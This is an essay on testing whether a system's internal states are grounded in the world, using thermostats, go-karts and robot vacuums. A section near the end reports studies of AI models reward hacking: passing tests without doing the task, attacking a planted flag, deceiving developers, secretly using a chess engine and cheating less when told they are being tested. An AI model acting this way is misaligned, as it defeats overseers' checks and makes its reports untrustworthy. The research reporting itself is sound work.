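Since watching is so misleading, Powers recommended pushing on the quantity that a system seems to control and looking for an effect that fails to appear. He set this out in an article for *Science* in 1973. The tester starts with a guess about the controlled quantity, q, which may be a single measurement or a combination of several. She chooses a disturbance that ought to change q, and works out from physics how large the change should be if nothing opposed it. She then applies the disturbance and measures what happens. If

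observed change in q / predicted change in q

is far below 1, then something is probably holding q steady.

She should also be able to find out what is keeping q nearly constant. The total change in q is the effect of the disturbance plus the effect of the system's output, so when the total is close to zero, some output must be nearly cancelling the disturbance. If the ratio is not small, she can try other definitions of q until she finds the one that gives the lowest ratio.

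Powers's example is a soldier standing at attention, who seems to be keeping his arm vertical. A sideways force of one kilogram should push a limp arm out about 30 degrees. The soldier's arm moves one degree, 1/30 of the expected amount, because his muscles push back with almost a kilogram of force.

In the model room, the tester predicts that a fall of 6 degrees outside will cool the room by 6 degrees. Once the room has settled, she finds no change, so the ratio is zero. The output responsible is the heater, which runs for an extra 20% of the time and adds 30 × 0.2 = 6 degrees.

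Many controllers do worse than this. Suppose another thermostat stores nothing, and runs the heater for 50% of the time plus 30 percentage points for each degree that the reading is below 20 °C. In the colder weather, the room settles at 19.4 °C, with the heater on 68% of the time. The ratio is 0.6/6, or 0.1. A formula from Powers and colleagues implies that the ratio is 1/(1 + G), where G, the loop gain, is the factor by which the loop multiplies a change in one trip round. Here a drop of one degree makes the heater run for an extra 30% of the time, which is enough to warm the room by 9 degrees, so G is 9.

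Suppose the thermostat hangs in the hall, and the same heating system also warms a bedroom. Somebody opens the bedroom window, and the bedroom cools by exactly as much as the tester predicted. She can then rule out both the bedroom's temperature and the average temperature of the two rooms as the controlled variable. The hall's temperature is still a candidate.

Researchers usually hope to find that changing one thing changes another, but here, as Powers and colleagues note, the expected effect is a negative result. They illustrate this with a study in which researchers played the sound of running water through a loudspeaker and beavers piled mud on the loudspeaker. The mud did nothing for any dam, but it was the right response to an unwanted noise, which fits the seemingly far-fetched guess that beavers build dams to get rid of the sound.

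The test needs a disturbance because a system can appear to pursue a goal without controlling anything. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken retells the psychologist William James's comparison of iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. The filings stop at a card placed in front of the magnet, whereas Romeo finds another way to Juliet when a wall is in front of her. In one of Marken's online demonstrations, three cars look equally purposeful as they follow a red car around the screen. When the viewer uses the mouse to push the red car off its path, only one car goes after it. The other two continue along the old route, which had matched the red car's only by coincidence.

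According to Marken, a car that keeps following the red car despite the disturbance is probably controlling the distance between them, though a better definition of the controlled variable may turn up later. A car that doesn't respond to the disturbance isn't controlling that distance, but it might be controlling something else, so no number of failed tests can show that a system has no purpose.

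The test belongs to a general theory of behaviour that Powers and two colleagues worked out in the 1950s and published in 1960. In this theory, everything that people and animals do is a way of controlling what they perceive. *A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015) favours the theory but acknowledges significant objections to it. The test does not depend on the theory being right. If a room doesn't cool as expected from physics, that is evidence of a controller, whether or not people work like thermostats.

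For a question about grounding, the test has a different limitation. A pass shows that some state in the system depends on q, or on something closely tied to q, and affects the output in a way that keeps q steady, but it doesn't show which part of the system that state is. We can open a thermostat's case and find the strip, but in a neural network with billions of internal values, finding the state may take most of the effort.

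### Setting the reading

Step 2 requires access to the inside of the device. The easiest change is to subtract 3 °C from the reading, so that the controller receives 17 when the room is at 20. The controller then turns up the heat until the reading is back to 20. By then the room is at 23 °C and the heater is running 60% of the time (5 + 18 = 23). The weather has not changed and nobody has touched the heater, so the change in A came from the change in X.

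The tester has changed how X depends on R, and X ended up at 20 again, so strictly speaking she has not set X to a value. Kennaway compares this kind of intervention to attaching a prosthesis rather than performing surgery. To carry out do(X) strictly, she has to hold the reading at one value whatever the room temperature is. If she holds it at 17, the fraction rises from 50% to 60% in twenty minutes. If she holds it at 23, it falls to 40%, and at 20 it stays at 50%. P(A | do(X)) therefore changes with X, as step 2 requires. This intervention also breaks the loop, so if she kept the reading at 17, the fraction would rise until the heater was running constantly and the room was at 35 °C.

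The third step compares the new action with what would have been appropriate if the reading were true. When the tester subtracts 3 °C from the reading, the heater ends up running 60% of the time. If the weather had really made the room 3 °C colder, because it was 2 °C outside instead of 5 °C, the heater would have needed to run 60% of the time to bring the room back to 20 °C (2 + 18 = 20). Running that much overheats the actual room, but it would be appropriate if the reading were true.

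We need this step because a state can follow the world and influence behaviour without the two being usefully connected. Suppose an electrician wires the controller backwards, so that a low reading reduces the heating. The reading still follows the room's temperature, and setting the reading still changes the heater, so the thermostat passes steps 1 and 2. But when the weather gets colder, the heater runs less, which makes the room colder still, until the heater is off and the room is at −1 °C. Step 3 distinguishes this thermostat from a normal one, which measuring mutual information could not do.

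To judge what would serve a system's goal, the tester has to know the goal. A thermostat's dial shows its goal, but for other systems the tester may have to infer it from the value at which the controlled variable settles. That is a good reason to disturb the whole loop before editing anything inside it.

For step 4, the tester holds the reading at 17 for twenty minutes and then releases it. The reading jumps to 23, the room's actual temperature in °C by then. The controller cuts the heating, and the room falls to 21.1 °C after twenty minutes and 20.1 °C after an hour, so sensing has corrected the error that the tester introduced.

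McCarthy's stuck valve shows how a system could fail this step. If his controller had kept a record that the valve was closed, a tester could have changed the record to "open", and the controller might well have sent its signal again. Such a record can guide action while it happens to be right, but nothing would have corrected it to match the valve after the tester stopped interfering.

Intervening inside the loop can also settle disagreements that observation alone can't. A greylag goose retrieves an egg from outside her nest by hooking her bill over it and rolling it back in. If an experimenter takes the egg away halfway through, she completes the movement anyway. The biologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen concluded that the movement was a fixed pattern that runs to its end once it has begun. Marken suggests that the goose is trying to restore the pressure of the egg against the back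 of her bill. Similarly, when the computer in his tracking task secretly disconnects the mouse from the cursor, people keep moving the mouse to correct an error that it no longer affects. Both explanations fit what the goose does. Lightly pushing one side of her bill after the egg has gone would help to separate them, because the push should change her movement only if pressure guides it.

### The same controller in a water tank

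Dennett pointed out that a thermostat's mechanism could just as well regulate the water level in a tank. Suppose an engineer replaces the strip with a float and the heater with a pump, and the water level in centimetres is 5 plus 30 times the fraction of the time the pump runs. With the set point still at 20, the pump runs half the time. A leak that would otherwise lower the level by 6 cm makes the pump run 70% of the time. If the tester holds the reading at 17 for twenty minutes, the pump goes from running 50% of the time to 60%, as the heater did.

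Everything inside the controller carries over to the tank, including the result of step 2. What changes is the result of step 1, because warming the room no longer affects the reading and raising the water does. The engineer could also have replaced only the sensor or only the output, which gives four possible arrangements:

| Sensor | Output | Does the reading follow the room's temperature? | Does setting the reading change the output? | Would the new output suit the room if the reading gave its temperature? |
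|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip in the room | Heater | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Float in the tank | Pump | No | Yes | No |
| Strip in the room | Pump | Yes | Yes | No |
| Float in the tank | Heater | No | Yes | Yes |

Setting the reading changes the output in all four cases, so a tester who only edits internal states can learn that a state affects behaviour without learning what it is about. With the strip connected to the pump, the reading still carries information about the room, which is enough for grounding by some standards, but the system does nothing to keep the room warm. With the float connected to the heater, each edit produces the right response for a room, which might fool a tester who stopped there. She would find the problem in step 4, because the reading would return to the water level when she released it.

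### The kidnap test

Flint wanted a definition of knowledge that would apply to any physical system, including one whose parts nobody has labelled. He had already rejected mutual information because it did not distinguish raw sensor data from a useful model built from that data. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, he tried defining knowledge by its effect on what a system does.

His first example is a computer that has to send a message to a satellite but has only enough power to transmit once. It scans the sky for radio signals and gradually combines these noisy observations into an estimate of the satellite's position. At the beginning, it has the same chance of finding the satellite wherever the satellite is. Just before transmitting, it will do very well if the satellite is where it estimated and very badly if the satellite is anywhere else.

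When a system learns about the world as it is, it comes to depend on the world being that way. In this respect knowledge makes it less adaptable, although we usually think of knowledge as having the opposite effect. Flint makes the same point about somebody from an isolated community who learns to use a search engine. She can now cope with far more situations, but she would be worse off than before in a world where search engines gave wrong answers.

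The kidnap test measures this dependence. The tester lets a system run in one environment, moves it without warning into another, and compares its performance there with how it would have performed had it started there. She repeats this for many similar environments. The more the move hurts performance, the more knowledge the system had built up about the first environment.

Flint applied the test to three computer-driven go-karts. The first uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next turn and plans its steering from that estimate. Suppose we could freeze the world as the go-kart enters a right turn, and replace the turn with a left one. The go-kart would have begun to commit to turning right and would need a few more observations to recover, so it would take the left turn worse than if it had approached that turn normally.

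The second go-kart drives straight ahead until it hits a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. Swapping the turn makes no difference, because it would have driven straight into the wall of a left turn anyway. The third also steers by bumping into walls, but it saves all the data from a large set of sensors to a hard drive. It therefore has more mutual information with the track than the go-kart that plans ahead, but the swap doesn't make it drive any worse, because the recordings don't affect how it drives. Measuring mutual information gave the wrong result for this go-kart, while the kidnap test result matches the common-sense view that it doesn't know the track in the way the planner does.

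The model thermostat does worse after a kidnapping too. Suppose the tester moves it from a room in a town where it is 5 °C outside to an identical room in a town where it is −1 °C. If the thermostat had been there all along, the room would be at 20 °C. Instead the room starts at 14 °C and takes more than an hour to recover. The total shortfall is 2 degree-hours, the same as being one degree too cold for two hours.

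But the reading doesn't cause the loss, since it falls to 14 straight away. The stored fraction of 50%, which was right for the warmer town, is out of date. If the tester changes it to 70% during the move, the loss disappears. So the kidnap test can show that some part of the system has adapted to its old surroundings, but she needs an intervention like step 2 to find out which part.

The cheaper thermostat stores no fraction, so it keeps the second room at 19.4 °C whether it has just arrived or has always been there. By Flint's measure it has built up no knowledge, even though its reading passes the first four steps. The kidnap test is designed to find models that take time to build, and it misses a state that updates as the world changes. To use the test on the reading, the tester has to make the reading lag, for example by wrapping the strip in insulation so that it stays at 20 °C for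 ten minutes after the move. For those ten minutes the heater runs half the time and the room is at 14 °C instead of 19.4 °C. This drop, caused by the outdated reading, shows that the thermostat was using the reading to keep the room warm.

### A map that nobody uses

Flint ended his essay with a case that the kidnap test gets wrong. A ship sails along a coast while somebody on board draws an accurate map of it, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. Changing the coastline halfway through the voyage would not have made anyone worse at anything, so according to the test no knowledge was building up on the ship. But an accurate map was taking shape on board, and Flint thought it would be strange to deny that it was knowledge just because nobody used it.

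One reader replied that if an unused map is knowledge, it's hard to see why the go-kart's unused recordings are not, since we could retrieve its hard drive and find accurate recordings. The reader suggested that the two differ in how much work it takes to use them. A sailor can read the shape of a bay directly off a map, but somebody with the go-kart's recordings would first have to calculate the shape of the track. This seems right, and it means that the kidnap test, which gives both a zero, gives the intuitive answer about the recorder for a reason that does not generalise.

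Another reader proposed a definition of using a map that resembles steps 2 and 3. A helmsman relies on the map if changing it changes his steering. He is using knowledge in it about the coast if it also lets him reach his destination from a wider range of starting conditions, and if seeing the coast would help him a lot without the map but little with it. To cover maps that nobody is using, we can ask whether he would use the map if somebody put it on his ship. But the reader pointed out that a helmsman on the other side of the world would have no use for the map even if he had it. We would have to change his destination as well, and it isn't clear how much we can change before we are no longer testing the original system.

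Flint had a practical reason for caring about unused knowledge. If he learned that his robot vacuum cleaner was unexpectedly building a model of human psychology, he would be concerned even if it wasn't acting on the model. He connected this with deception by machine-learning systems. In such cases, it might be unwise to rely on a system's own answers about what it has learned.

A vacuum cleaner like that would pass step 1, since its model would change as it observed different people. It would fail step 2, because editing the model would not affect how it cleaned. Moving it to a different family's house would not make it clean any worse. A tester who looked only at its behaviour would see an ordinary vacuum cleaner. To find the model, she would have to search its internal states for something that changes with the people in the house, and she would then have only a correlation. Failing step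 2 shows only that the system is not using the state for its present task, so she could give it a task that understanding people would help with, such as staying out of their way, and try editing the model again.

### False passes and false failures

A system may pass one or more of the steps for the wrong reason:

- The quantity is steady because something passive is holding it. Thick stone walls can keep a church cool on a hot day, and a nail stops a board from moving. In such cases no powered output increases to oppose the disturbance. A steady push may also leave a lasting change in proportion to its size, as Kennaway notes of a ball in a bowl.
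- The action matches the disturbance by arrangement. A timer that runs the heater longer at night will seem to respond to cold nights. It does nothing when the tester cools the room at noon.
- The state follows something that usually accompanies the referent. Powers mentions rats that went on responding to a signal light after the bulb had burned out, provided that the relay that switched it clicked loudly enough. The mistake comes to light when the two things occur separately.
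- The intervention has upset the system. A thermostat that receives a reading of −200 °C may shut down because of a fault. The action then fails to vary smoothly with the size of the edit, or to reverse when the edit is in the other direction.
- The kidnapping itself does the damage. A go-kart might crash because the swap jolted it. If so, it will do just as badly after a swap between two identical turns.

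Other systems fail even though their states have the right connections:

- Control is so good that the reading and the room hardly vary, and the tester finds no correlation. Once she disconnects the heater, the reading follows the room.
- The disturbance is too strong or too fast. At −15 °C outside, the model heater runs constantly and the room still only reaches 15 °C. The output is at its limit, and the system resists smaller or slower disturbances normally.
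- The set point has moved. If the soldier in Powers's example is pointing at a passing helicopter, his arm drifts upwards over several seconds, as though he were not controlling its position. He still resists a quick push at any point along the way.
- The system has no suitable action available. On a day when it is 25 °C outside the heater is already off, so raising the reading to 28 has no effect. Lowering it to 17 turns the heater on.
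- Another state does the same job. A thermostat that responds to the colder of two sensors will ignore an increase in one of them. It responds when the tester raises both.
- The state is up to date before the tester can measure any loss, like the reading in the cheaper thermostat. Covering the sensor during the move makes the loss appear.
- The system has not yet had a use for the state, as with the map on the ship. Edits to it begin to affect behaviour when a task comes along that needs it.

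## Telling the thing itself from the sensor reading

Any system with a sensor may be following the wrong thing, as Powers's rats followed a click instead of a light. The same doubt applies to a thermostat. The air warms the strip, the strip changes the current in a wire, and the controller takes its reading from the current. The reading rises and falls with all three, so it is unclear which of them it is about.

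Philosophers call the strip and the wire proximal, meaning close to the sensor, and the room distal, meaning further out in the world. We would like the reading to be about the room, since people buy thermostats to control the temperature of rooms. But it is hard to find anything in the thermostat that makes the reading about the room rather than the strip.

### Disturbing one link at a time

In everyday use, the air temperature, the strip temperature and the current change together, so a tester has to separate them. In the model room, where it is 5 °C outside and the set point is 20 °C, she might put a lamp beside the thermostat that keeps the strip 3 °C warmer than the air. The reading jumps to 23 °C, and the controller reduces the heating until the reading returns to 20 °C. By then the heater is running 40% of the time, which keeps the room 12 °C warmer than outside, at 17 °C. She could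 instead introduce a fault in the wire that adds as much current as 3 °C of warming would. The room again ends up at 17 °C, but this time the strip is also at 17 °C.

| Disturbance | Room | Strip | Current, as a temperature | Heater running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | 50% |
| 6 °C colder outside | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | 70% |
| Lamp beside the strip | 17 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | 40% |
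| Fault in the wire | 17 °C | 17 °C | 20 °C | 40% |

Only the current returns to its old value every time, so by Powers's test it is the controlled variable. Testing with cold weather would not have identified the controlled variable, because the thermostat holds the room, the strip and the current steady against the cold. The lamp rules out the room, because the room's temperature changed when it would have stayed at 20 °C with the heater stuck at 50%, and the faulty wire rules out the strip.

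The tester can confirm this by breaking the loop as before, this time holding the strip at 20 °C with a small heating and cooling element. Taking the air from 17 to 23 °C now has no effect on the reading:

P(reading | do(air), do(strip)) = P(reading | do(strip))

If an experimenter holds the air at 20 °C and heats the thermostat's strip to 23 °C, the reading follows the strip's temperature, unless she also holds the current constant.

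The same thing happens in any single chain of causes. Mutual information can never increase with distance along the chain:

I(reading; air) ≤ I(reading; strip) ≤ I(reading; current)

A tester who looks for whatever the state follows most closely will therefore always pick the last link in the causal chain before it. By that method, a person looking at a horse would have a state about activity in the optic nerve. That can't be what we mean by grounding, so the tester needs another reason to say that a thermostat's state is about the room rather than the sensor reading.

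The engineer's purpose is one candidate, but theories of function disagree about how far out a function reaches, as they did over the frog.

### Armstrong's sets of environments

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, looks instead at how widely a state goes on matching the thing. In his proposal, an internal variable X is a symbol of an external variable x relative to a set of environments E, and it is a good symbol if X predicts x well across E. He suggests measuring this by mutual information or by the conditional entropy H(x|X), which is the uncertainty about x that remains once we know X. The two are related by

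I(X;x) = H(x) − H(x|X)

Conditional entropy and mutual information can disagree when x hardly varies. If E contains only rooms at exactly 20 °C and the reading has stuck at 20, no uncertainty about the temperature remains, so the stuck reading is a perfect symbol by conditional entropy. But the mutual information is zero, because there was no uncertainty for the reading to reduce. A good score on conditional entropy therefore means little unless E includes rooms at different temperatures.

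Armstrong includes E in the definition because of how people argue about understanding. Somebody who claims that X stands for x gives an example in which they match. A critic then describes an environment in which they don't match, and concludes that the system never really understood x. Armstrong thinks Searle is making this kind of objection when he denies that thermostats have beliefs, since their internal variables match the temperature poorly in general. Searle would surely disagree, because the characters in his robot could match the world perfectly without the man inside understanding them. Still, as an account of grounding, the proposal has the advantage of being measurable.

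The choice of E also limits which meanings she can tell apart. A neural network that learned from pictures of black cats and white dogs may seem to classify animals when it is classifying colours. Armstrong argues that asking which it is doing has no real meaning within those pictures, because every cat in them is black and every dog is white. A white cat or a black dog is needed to separate the two, as the lamp was needed to separate the room from the strip.

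He compares a thermostat, a human and an idealised superintelligent robot that is highly motivated to record the correct temperature. For the human, he uses a considered estimate of the temperature rather than the bodily feeling of warmth, which a fever, anger or a recent walk in the cold can distort.

In the laboratory, the states of the human, the thermostat and the robot all match the temperature. In ordinary life, the sun may shine on the thermostat, or somebody may replace its wire with another. Its state still matches the current but may no longer match the temperature, so Armstrong concludes that "measuring current" is a better description of what it does. The human and the robot still match the temperature in these conditions, and also when a rather dumb adversary tries to fool them, but the thermostat fails against that adversary. A very intelligent adversary fools the human too,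 but not the robot. Even the robot fails in some possible environments, because no computable system can succeed in all of them.

Armstrong asks whether the human's failure shows that people don't understand what temperature is, and answers "perhaps". But he points out that the right information might let the human correct the estimate, whereas no information would help the thermostat. This comparison seems to measure whether a system can use the information that its sensor is wrong, which the size of the set does not measure.

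He later offered an example he considered better, since people are not very sensitive to temperature. The task is to detect whether a human is in a greenhouse that started out empty. The simplest detector is an alarm that goes off when the door opens and breaks a circuit. But a burglar can climb in through a window, and the wind can open the door when nobody is there, so the alarm is a much better symbol of the circuit than of an intruder. A heat-sensing camera works in more environments, though paint on the lens blocks its view and a bear might set it off. A human guard is harder to fool, a resourceful person with a lot of money and no other duties is harder still, and a superintelligent robot is the hardest of all.

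A better detector can fail in some environments where a worse one works. If the burglar paints over the lens and walks in through the door, the alarm works and the camera doesn't. Someone disguised as a table might fool the guard but not the camera. Armstrong therefore gives each environment a probability, favouring simple ones that fit what we know about the world, and compares detectors by the total probability of the environments in which each works. He would bet that the totals follow the order above.

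Some readers objected that the proposal assumes what it should explain, because Armstrong starts with X and x already picked out. One said he had assumed an ontology, a list of the things that exist. Another wrote that using variables as the basic unit takes the connection between mind and world for granted, when people understand a cup by using it long before they have a word for it. Armstrong acknowledged that he had taken the internal variables as given, and left the problem of finding them to another essay. The problem is serious for neural networks, because a tester who tries enough combinations of internal values will find one that matches almost anything.

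Armstrong's later work strengthens the objection. In it, an observer judges whether another agent's symbols are grounded by how far she would trust them in place of her own estimates. Suppose a man feels fear and disgust together only when he is cold. The observer can treat the combination as a single symbol for "cold" and use it to predict the temperature correctly. Armstrong accepts that she will then consider the symbol well grounded even if the man has no such symbol. This may well describe how we learn from one another, but it makes grounding depend on an outside interpreter. We could test whose symbol it is with an intervention, by making the man frightened and disgusted in a warm room. If he didn't reach for a coat, the symbol was probably the observer's.

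### Getting past the sensor

A guard has several advantages over a door alarm, and engineers can build some of them into a thermostat. The simplest is a second sensor. If the controller averages two strips and the lamp warms one of them by 3 °C, the room settles at 18.5 °C instead of 17 °C. If the controller uses the middle reading of three strips, the room stays at 20 °C, because the strip beside the lamp is at 23 °C but the other two are still at 20 °C.

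If the lamp moves at random from one strip to another, the middle reading follows the room's temperature more closely than it follows any single strip. The earlier inequality no longer applies to the individual strips, because none of them is the only route from the room to the reading. This is a good reason for Shea's reluctance to say that a system responding to a single cue has states about the world.

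A model of how sensors fail can also help a controller tell the room's temperature from the sensor's reading. Suppose the controller has one strip, an outdoor thermometer and the equation for the room. With the heater running half the time and 5 °C outside, it can calculate that the room should be at 20 °C. If the strip reads 23 °C, something is wrong, but the cause might be a lamp beside the strip or a crowd of guests warming the air.

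To find out whether the lamp or the guests raised the reading, the system needs an action whose result would differ in the two cases. Running the heater for an extra 10% of the time wouldn't help, since the reading would rise by 3 °C either way. If the system moves the strip away from the lamp, the reading falls to 20 °C if the lamp was responsible and stays at 23 °C if the room is really warm. Moving the strip also fixes the fault. Armstrong makes a similar point about a thermometer in the sun, which a human or a robot could move into the shade.

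Adding sensors doesn't settle the question for good. Warming two of the three strips with lamps will raise the middle reading by 3 °C and leave the room at 17 °C again. Someone who controlled every strip and the outdoor thermometer, and could anticipate each check, could make the system's state follow whatever they liked. The world affects a system's state only through its inputs, however many there are, so a sceptic can always say that the state is about those inputs taken together.

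That reply becomes less plausible as the system improves. With one strip, "the strip is cold" is as simple a description as "the room is cold". Once the system compares strips, allows for faults and moves its sensors, many different input patterns lead it to turn up the heat, and they have little in common except a cold room. Bennett's unity condition then favours describing the system's state as being about the room, but only to a degree, and a clever enough adversary can still produce one of those patterns in a warm room.

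### When the goal is the reading

A system with good sensors and a good model of the world may still not use them to pursue the thing itself. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that earns a reward for seeing no mess. It could earn the reward either by cleaning up or by shutting off its vision.

An ordinary thermostat can't warm its strip without warming the air. Suppose an engineer lets the controller adjust the lamp shining on the strip as well as switch the heater, and programs it to keep the reading at 20 °C using as little power as possible. If the lamp uses less power than the heater, the controller will leave the heater off. The room then cools to 5 °C while the lamp keeps the strip at 20 °C. Extra actions can therefore help a system check its sensors, as moving the strip did, or let it keep the reading at 20 °C without heating the room.

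The robot's internal map may be perfectly accurate about where the mess is. The robot might even need a good model of itself and the room to work out that blocking its camera would bring the reward. Its state would then be about the mess by any of the tests so far, but its goal would be about the camera image. A tester can check which goal a robot has by covering the camera while the floor is dirty. The robot has a reason to uncover the camera if its goal is a clean floor, but a reason to leave it covered if its goal is to see no mess.

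### How often current models satisfy the check instead

Developers of language models face the same problem, because they often reward a model for passing an automatic check, such as a set of tests on a program it wrote. When a model passes the check without doing the task as intended, AI researchers call it reward hacking.

One way to measure it is to keep a second check out of the model's sight. *SpecBench* (2026) uses visible tests that try each feature of a program separately and hidden tests that try the features together. The reward hacking gap is

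Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 0.35. In the benchmark, any gap above zero counts as a sign that the model has optimised for the visible tests. But an honest programmer with limited skill might also write a program with a gap, since it is harder to make features work together than separately.

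Impossible tasks avoid this ambiguity, because a model that passes the check can't have done the task. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates of hacking on impossible tasks, with and without an instruction not to hack:

| Model | Coding, no instruction | Coding, told not to hack | Computer use, no instruction | Computer use, told not to hack |
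|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model did better in every column. The instruction reduced hacking in three of the four comparisons, but the older model hacked more on computer-use tasks when told not to.

Rates of cheating during training depend heavily on whether researchers count attempts or successes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (two versions of one model), covers training on a large family of coding tasks. The model earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. It tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials far more often. On the tasks it shared with recent models, every model did this in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes,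 and the new model had the lowest rate. The very low success rate therefore partly reflects how well the checks worked.

On new computer-use tasks outside its training, the model hacked about 15% of the time. Anthropic then audited its computer-use training tasks and found that around half either rewarded hacking or left an opening for it. Anthropic had tested these tasks on older, less capable models, which missed some of the openings. The checks had tracked whether the task was done well enough with weaker models, but stopped doing so with a stronger one. Much the same happens to Armstrong's human when the adversary becomes more intelligent.

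Some later results look much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, where a model succeeds by capturing a hidden "flag". Testers planted an easier flag in the surrounding test equipment, which the model was not supposed to attack. With production safeguards off and reasoning effort at maximum, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted flag 55.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the real problem 1.3% of the time. OpenAI had not trained Astra on planted flags, though it had penalised cheating on other tasks. OpenAI cautions that the zero rate is limited evidence about other situations.

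Several kinds of misbehaviour suddenly fell to near zero. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted by Transformer, was not encouraged, because he thought the fall suggested that OpenAI had suppressed specific problems without changing the drives behind them. In a separate simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra went outside the scope of a difficult security task and deceived outside developers.

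In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told Astra that he was testing its ability to play chess and left a chess engine within reach. Astra used the engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang thought that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. When he defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, and a true rate of 45% would still give no cases about one time in twenty, but the drop from 20 out of 20 is too large to put down to chance. So part of what looked like a preference for the check came from Astra reading the instructions in a way Hoang hadn't intended. The ambiguity doesn't explain why Astra didn't disclose that it had used the engine.

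Telling a model that it is being tested can also change how often it cheats. In November, peralice ran Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks with planted shortcuts (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). It cheated about 10% of the time on average, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. On one task where it did cheat, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work, and the large effect comes from a single task. If it holds more widely, a low cheating rate in a recognisable test may reflect the test more than the model's behaviour when nobody seems to be measuring it.

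## A cleaning robot with a map and one without

A thermostat has so few internal states that testing its reading comes close to testing the whole machine. A cleaning robot can have thousands, and some may pass the test while others fail.

For years the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by iRobot, had no map. MIT Technology Review's *The Roomba Now Sees and Maps a Home* (2015) describes it as moving more or less at random and changing direction when its sensors detected an obstacle or the top of a flight of steps. iRobot still sold over 14 million Roombas in a decade, according to Leswing's *Roomba 980 robot smarter, yet still dumb enough to bash into walls* (2015).

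Suppose our first robot works like this, and also slows down when it detects dirt. Its two relevant internal states are a bump signal and a dirt signal, and both do well in the test. If a tester scatters flour on the floor, the dirt signal rises and the robot slows down. If she raises the signal electrically over a clean patch, the robot slows down there too, as it should if there were flour. When she stops interfering, the signal falls again. The signal may only be about what happens at the sensor, as with the thermostat's strip, but it does track the dirt under the robot. The robot keeps no record of where it has been, so it may cover one corner five times and miss another.

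The second robot draws a map, estimates its own position on it, and marks the areas it has cleaned. The 2015 Roomba 980 was an early example. TechRepublic's *Cracking Open the Roomba 980 robot vacuum* counted more than 15 sensors, including a low-resolution camera and sensors that measure how far the wheels have turned. According to CIO's *iRobot’s new Roomba 980 vacuum features room-mapping technology and Wi-Fi*, the camera uses distinctive patterns of light and dark, such as windows, as landmarks. A later model, the i7, also finds its place on maps from earlier cleaning sessions, as IEEE Spectrum explained in a review.

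### Finding a position on an unfinished map

A robot in an unfamiliar house needs a map to work out where it is, but it also needs to know where it is to draw an accurate map. *Simultaneous localisation and mapping*, or SLAM, is the name for estimating both together. In the notation of *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026), slightly simplified, the software estimates

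P(x, M | z, u)

where x is the robot's position and heading, M is the map, z is everything the robot has sensed so far, and u is every movement it has made. The software updates this estimate in a repeating cycle:

1. It predicts the new position from the old one and the motion of the wheels. Wheels slip, so the prediction is less certain than the estimate it started from.
2. It works out what the robot should sense from the predicted position, given the map, and compares this with what the robot does sense.
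3. It corrects the position and the map to reduce the mismatch, giving more weight to whichever source is more reliable.

For example, the robot may estimate from its wheels that it is 4.0 m from its charger, with a typical error of 0.2 m, and from its view of a window that it is 3.7 m away, with a typical error of 0.1 m. When errors follow a bell curve, the best weight for each estimate is proportional to one over the square of its typical error, so the window estimate gets four times the weight of the wheel estimate. The corrected estimate is (4.0 + 4 × 3.7)/5 = 3.76 m.

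If the software did only the first step, the estimate would follow the wheels even while they were spinning in place on the fringe of a rug. McCarthy's heating controller had the same weakness, since it could not detect that the valve had stuck. The comparison with the window connects the estimate to the house. Small errors still build up, and the estimate drifts. *Towards Ubiquitous Mapping and Localization for Dynamic Indoor Environments* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to recognise the starting point when the robot returns to it. The gap between the estimated position and the starting point then shows how far the estimate has drifted.

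### Overwriting the position

Suppose the robot is 1 m from the kitchen's west wall and the doorway to the hall is 5 m from that wall. To leave, the robot drives 4 m east and turns. If a tester covers the camera and changes the robot's estimate of its distance from the wall from 1 m to 3 m, the robot drives 2 m, turns too early and runs into a cupboard. Driving 2 m would have been right if the robot had been 3 m from the wall. The estimate therefore passes the second and third steps of the test.

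For the fourth step, the tester uncovers the camera and sees whether the estimate recovers. Take a simpler version in which the robot can only be in the kitchen or the hall. It is really in the hall, but the tester has set the estimate to 90% kitchen and 10% hall. The camera then detects a tall bright shape. From the hall, it would detect one 80% of the time, because of the window there. From the kitchen, it would detect one 20% of the time, because the oven door sometimes looks similar. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by how likely the sighting would be in that room, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

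P(kitchen | sighting) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18/0.26 ≈ 69%

A second sighting starts from this result instead of from 90%, and so on:

| Sightings | Kitchen | Hall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 3 | 12% | 88% |

Each sighting of the window divides the odds in favour of the kitchen by four, taking them from 9 to 1 to 2.25 to 1 and then to about 0.56 to 1. A look that fails to see the window multiplies the odds by four, but a robot in the hall fails to see it less often than it sees it. The calculation treats each look as independent evidence, but ten frames from a camera that hasn't moved are closer to one look than to ten.

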